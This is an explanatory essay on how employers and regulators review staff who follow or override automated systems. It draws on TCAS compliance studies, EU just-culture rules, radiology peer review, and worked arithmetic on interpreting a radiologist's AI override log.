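In their own experiment, Almog and colleagues paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. They told some workers that ChatGPT would judge the captions and others that a human graduate would. The best 30% of captions for each photograph earned a $1 bonus. Workers competed only with others who had the same kind of judge, so believing that one judge was more lenient gave them no reason to try less hard.

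| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Average time (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's grade (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Graduate students' grade (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected an AI judge wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often, which Almog and colleagues treat as a sign of outside help, including from AI. It is less clear whether their work was worse. ChatGPT graded it lower, while the graduate students graded it slightly higher. The researchers conclude that it was worse because, among captions of equal length, both kinds of judge preferred those written for a human. But expecting an AI judge also made the captions longer, so comparing only captions of equal length removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

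Workers who expected a human judge also said that a high score made them happier, so people may take more care when they think someone will appreciate the result. The experiment had no group without a judge, and captioning a photograph has little in common with deciding whether a child is safe. The reason field in a decision log is the closest equivalent to the caption. The experiment suggests that if staff know only an AI system will read their reasons, they will write longer ones, paste more of them, and spend less time on each.

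## Pilots and radiologists whose disagreements are reviewed without punishment

Airlines also check how closely their staff follow a computer, and they want pilots to obey collision warnings nearly every time. But European rules require this monitoring to be non-punitive. A pilot who departs from an instruction can normally expect a confidential conversation, whereas care managers at naviHealth reportedly risked discipline. Some radiology departments also review disagreements between colleagues without punishment. An employer that keeps a decision log could adopt ideas from both airlines and radiology departments.

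### An instruction to climb or descend

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks signals from other aircraft. It first alerts the crew to nearby traffic. If a collision looks possible, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb, descend, level off or keep within a range of vertical speeds. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), the designers of TCAS chose vertical manoeuvres because airliners can usually move up or down more easily than sideways.

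TCAS follows fixed rules and does not learn from data. When both aircraft have it, the two systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot who does the opposite may fly into the other aircraft's path.

*Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) recounts how two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The crew of a DHL aircraft descended as TCAS, the collision avoidance system, instructed. TCAS instructed the crew of a Bashkirian Airlines aircraft to climb, but they descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. The aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. Before the collision, it was unclear whether crews should follow the controller or TCAS, and the investigators recommended requiring them to follow TCAS.

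The current rules are in *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. Pilots must respond to an advisory within five seconds, even if a controller has told them otherwise. They may deviate from it only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority. Seeing another aircraft is not an accepted reason to deviate, because that aircraft may not be the one that triggered the advisory.

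Few AI systems give people as strong a reason to obey as TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in aircraft. A loan officer who overrules a recommendation does not risk a collision, and she has more time to decide than the 15 to 35 seconds that a TCAS advisory usually leaves. Aviation is therefore a better guide to how employers should treat people who override a computer than to how often people should override one.

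### What the radar recordings show

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analysed a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. In more than nine million flight hours, crews received 1,256 initial advisories, or roughly one every 7,000 hours. The study used two methods to assess 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The table combines its results with figures from *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study.

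| | Strict method: followed | Strict method: opposite | Adjusted method: followed | Adjusted method: right direction but too weak | Adjusted method: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 8 seconds | 38% | 34% | 55% | 31% | 1% |
| After 12 seconds | 55% | 17% | 54% | 28% | 1% |

The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed TCAS required. The adjusted method compares it with the speed a good pilot could have reached by that point. This assumes five seconds to react, then a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second.

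Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS instructs the pilot to climb at 1,500. Eight seconds later, a pilot who responds exactly as expected under the rules will have been correcting for three seconds, but the aircraft will still be descending at about 550 feet per minute. The strict method counts this as an opposite response, while the adjusted method counts it as compliance. At 12 seconds, the aircraft is climbing at nearly 1,400 feet per minute, which both methods count as compliance because they allow a margin of 300 feet per minute.

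One pilot in three therefore seemed to have done the opposite of what TCAS instructed, largely because of how the researchers defined "opposite". In the *IFATCA IFALPA joint statement on TCAS*, the international associations of pilots and controllers repeated the strict method's 38% and 34%, called the trend alarming and urged more training. Even by the adjusted method, nearly half of the responses fell short. Compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 33% by either method.

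*Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites earlier research that also found low compliance. In that research, 64% of responses were in the right direction but too slow or too gentle, and 23% were in the opposite direction, though some of those pilots may have been flying under visual rules.

Pilots themselves report far fewer departures from advisories. *TCAS RA Survey* describes a voluntary survey covering the five years to 2017. Its 3,800 responses led to an estimate that crews do not follow about 11% of advisories. Part of the gap probably arises because pilots who react too weakly, for example by climbing too slowly, may sincerely remember having complied. Volunteers may also be more careful than the average pilot.

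The survey also covers pilots' reasons for departing from the instruction, which radar cannot measure. In 45% of these cases, they had seen the other aircraft and decided to rely on their eyes. In 15%, the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 11% they were close to the ground. About 38% of the departures may have been legitimate. One that was not occurred in November 2011, when a Finnair crew who could see a Thomas Cook aircraft kept descending despite an instruction to climb. The Thomas Cook crew had correctly started to descend, but TCAS then had to change their instruction to a climb.

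Michalski and Drozdowski's figures show that poor compliance has persisted in an industry that has practised non-punitive review for years. The figures can't establish whether such review makes pilots comply more, because the study did not examine why pilots did not comply and had no comparison group of airlines without monitoring.

### After the flight

Suppose a crew receives an advisory to climb, sees the other aircraft pass well below and barely climbs. After landing, their airline downloads the flight data, and its software finds the advisory. IATA and EUROCONTROL want airlines to assess every advisory, including those that crews followed, because advisories are rare. An analyst compares the recorded vertical speed with the required one and classes the response as "too weak". The other classes are "followed", "no response", "opposite" and "excessive".

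The analyst normally does not know who was flying. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum's *Preparing a Memorandum of Understanding for an FDM Programme* (2015), a guide to agreements between airlines and their crews, describes a "gatekeeper". Only this person, typically a representative of the pilots' association, may connect the data with a name. Some software gives each pilot a code number, so analysts can notice that one person repeatedly has the same difficulty without knowing who it is.

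If the crew filed a safety report, the airline's safety staff can usually approach them directly. Otherwise the gatekeeper contacts them, asks for a report and holds a confidential conversation. The guide treats speaking to the crew as essential before anyone concludes that a pilot handled the aircraft badly. The crew might explain that a ground warning sounded at the same time, in which case they were right to ignore TCAS. In this example, they say they thought seeing the traffic was enough. IATA and EUROCONTROL suggest replaying an animation of the flight with both pilots and, if possible, a training captain.

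The airline can then classify the cause as well as the response. If one crew misunderstood the rule, a briefing or a simulator session may be enough. If dozens of crews give the same explanation, the airline should change its training for everyone. The survey found, for instance, that pilots seem to react better in real encounters if their instructors did not warn them before practice advisories.

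Sometimes the equipment is at fault. After monitoring revealed problems with an earlier version of TCAS, engineers replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", which tells the pilot what to do. A company that only disciplined pilots for misunderstanding the old instruction would not have changed it. Airbus now offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace and another that helps crews fly them correctly.

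Afterwards the airline checks new flight data to see whether the change worked. The forum's guide says airlines should not use the data to rank pilots or make decisions about their careers. It suggests removing identities after six months and keeping the remaining data for five years. But if retraining fails and the concern continues, the pilot's record goes to the head of crew training.

### What just culture protects

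The policy behind this process is called just culture. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff and others for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts".

The regulation requires captains and other aviation staff to report dangerous events within 72 hours. Employers may not penalise anyone who files a report, or anyone it mentions, because of the information in it. Authorities may not use the report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or cases where someone seriously disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional duty.

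National criminal law still applies, and member states can choose whether to extend the protection to civil and criminal courts. A pilot who is protected from punishment by her employer can therefore still be prosecuted.

Flight recordings come under a separate rule, because an airline can learn about an event from its data even if nobody reports it. This rule requires monitoring of large aeroplanes to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of the data. The UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring-aeroplanes* contains the same wording in British law. The *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025), from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), describes an update that brings the protection of crews' identities into line with the protection of reporters. It also recommends protecting the data consistently when an airline uses them for something other than safety. The changes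 apply two years after publication, so airlines do not yet have to follow them.

That recommendation addresses a danger with any decision log. A bank could promise to use its log only to improve the AI system, then consult it two years later when choosing whom to make redundant. Loan officers who foresee this will act as if the bank had made no promise.

The United States has similar programmes. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*, a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers the analysis of flight data. Airlines should remove anything that could identify them before sending combined data to the FAA. The FAA protects this data as voluntarily submitted safety information. In Aviation Safety Action Programs, the airline, the FAA and usually a union jointly decide how to respond to employees' reports. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and removes names from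 the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an inadvertent violation to NASA within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

### Who draws the line

Just culture depends on someone deciding whether a mistake was honest or grossly negligent. In *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Langejan (2023) concludes that it is unrealistic to expect one common European understanding of that boundary. Under the definition, the answer depends on the person, so a new co-pilot might be excused for something that would be negligent in a captain with 20 years' experience.

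Outcome bias makes it harder to draw the line fairly, because the crew who barely climbed would probably seem more reckless if the other aircraft had nearly hit them. An airline could reduce this bias by having a panel classify the decision before learning how the encounter ended. Pilots' representatives could sit on the panel, since the forum's guide recommends involving them in cases of suspected gross negligence.

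The promise of protection may also fail in practice. The regulation asks aviation authorities and courts to agree in advance on how to balance justice with the need for safety information, but by 2021 only seven member states had any such arrangement. Each country must also have a body to which staff can complain. Luxembourg's government explains on its *Just Culture Body* page that staff can notify that body if an employer breaches the protection. But when officials asked 31 people from the industry whether they knew of such a body in their own country, only four said yes.

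### Scores and conversations in radiology

Radiologists have both graded their disagreements and discussed them without grades. *Quality care and safety know no borders* describes RADPEER, a scoring programme of the American College of Radiology. When a radiologist reads a new scan, she often looks at the patient's previous one and the report a colleague wrote about it. Under RADPEER, she scores how far she agrees with that report. The college originally used a scale of 1 to 4 and later shortened it to three points. Radiologists can compare their scores confidentially with those of their peers.

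Scores give insurers, regulators and the public the documented proof they want that radiologists are competent, which conversations do not. But the scorer may know the colleague she is grading, which gives her a reason to be lenient. She may also have seen how the patient's illness developed, and hindsight can make her too harsh. Scoring the first reading also treats the second as correct, although the second radiologist may be the one who is wrong.

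Peer learning replaces grades with discussion. *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes this approach in one hospital's abdominal imaging department. Radiologists and trainees submit some cases because the programme requires it and others because they think colleagues could learn from them. They submit most cases through the dictation software they already use for reports. A committee of colleagues meets monthly to review the cases for lessons. The department describes the process as non-punitive and says it satisfies the bodies that require peer review, so a hospital may not need individual grades to prove that it checks its doctors' work.

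Some programmes combine the two approaches. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* describes a pilot study in which software randomly selected earlier scans for radiologists to review and score during the normal working day. Cases given either of the two worst scores went to group meetings. Most of the radiologists found such meetings valuable, and the group later made participation compulsory in its clinics.

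Radiologists who choose which cases to submit for review will tend to pick the instructive ones. These make for a good meeting but cannot be used to estimate how often mistakes happen. That requires a random sample, in which most cases will be dull. A department that treated the number of voluntary submissions as an error rate would penalise the radiologists who submitted the most cases.

The pilot study measured whether radiologists could fit the reviews into their work and whether they valued them, but it did not establish that patients received more accurate diagnoses. Similarly, aviation accident rates in Europe have fallen since the just culture regulation came into force, but other safety measures also took effect over that period, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from protecting people who report.

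### Better units reported more errors

A team that works well can have a higher count of errors than one that works badly. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied medication errors in eight hospital units. Units with better leadership and teamwork had higher rates of detected errors, the opposite of what she had expected. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results visited the units, and his impressions of how open they were fitted this explanation.

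Eight units are a small sample, and Edmondson did not assign their managers at random. The better-led units might have made more errors for another reason, such as having sicker patients. But her explanation is plausible, because a mistake is recorded only if someone notices it and is willing to mention it.

If one unit makes 20 errors and reports 15, while another makes 30 and reports 5, a manager who compares the reports will think the second unit is three times as safe. If she rewards it, the first unit will learn to report fewer errors. A bank that stops punishing officers for overrides could face the same problem, because officers may start recording disagreements they used to keep to themselves. The number of overrides would then rise even if nobody's judgment had changed.

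### Reading an override log

Hospitals could extend peer learning to disagreements between radiologists and AI. The scan-reading company that runs its AI after the radiologist has signed the report already does part of this by having a second radiologist settle each disagreement. Radiologists could then meet to discuss why the AI and the first radiologist differed. Little research has tested whether this would work as well as discussing disagreements between colleagues, and hospitals would need a fair way to read the log.

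Suppose an AI marks 100 scans as normal, but five of those patients have cancer. A radiologist checks every scan and can either agree or order a further test. She overrides the AI on 60% of the scans where it is wrong and 10% of those where it is right. The expected results, which need not be whole numbers, are:

| | AI right (95) | AI wrong (5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She overrides | 9.5 | 3 | 12.5 |
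| She agrees | 85.5 | 2 | 87.5 |

Only 3 of her 12.5 overrides per 100 scans are right. The AI alone would be correct on 95% of the scans, but her overrides lower that to 88.5% because they add 9.5 mistakes and remove 3. A manager who counted wrong overrides, or even measured overall accuracy, would conclude that she should stop overriding the AI.

That conclusion assumes that a missed cancer and an unnecessary test are equally bad. Suppose a missed cancer does r times as much harm as an unnecessary test. The AI alone causes harm of 5r. With the radiologist, the harm is 2r + 9.5. Her overrides are worthwhile when:

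3r > 9.5, or r > 3.2 (rounded)

If a missed cancer is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary test, the radiologist's checking reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 100 unnecessary tests to 49.5. A colleague who always agreed with the AI would have no wrong overrides but would miss all five cancers.

The share of wrong overrides also depends heavily on the AI. Suppose the same radiologist works with a system that is wrong on 20 scans out of 100, and still overrides 60% of its errors and 10% of its correct answers. She will make 12 right overrides and 8 wrong ones, raising accuracy from 80% to 84%. Her skill is the same, but 60% of her overrides are now right instead of 24%. A hospital that upgraded its AI could therefore make its radiologists look worse.

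The overrides alone cannot show how many cancers she missed. Compare her with a radiologist who makes the same number of right and wrong overrides while checking a weaker AI:

| Per 100 scans | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed | 5 | 15 |
| Right overrides | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong overrides | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Cancers missed by both the AI and the radiologist | 2 | 12 |
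| Share of agreements that are wrong | 2.3% | 13.7% |

Suppose one radiologist catches 60% of the AI's errors and another only 20%. A reviewer who reads only their overrides will see no difference, because the cancers they missed are all in cases where they agreed with the AI. Their hospital therefore needs to sample agreements too, as airlines do when they assess the advisories that crews followed.

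The sample of agreements has to be large enough to reveal missed cancers. Ten agreements from the second radiologist would contain no missed cancer about 23% of the time, and ten from the first would contain none about 79% of the time, so finding none would prove little. A sample of 100 from each would contain about 14 missed cancers for the second and two for the first.

Checking even 100 agreements gives only a rough estimate of the share of the AI's errors a radiologist catches. If reviewers check 100 of the first radiologist's agreements from 1,000 scans and find two missed cancers, she could plausibly have caught anywhere from about a third to over 90% of the AI's errors. That estimate is good enough for choosing scans for a peer-learning meeting, but too uncertain for deciding whether she keeps her job.
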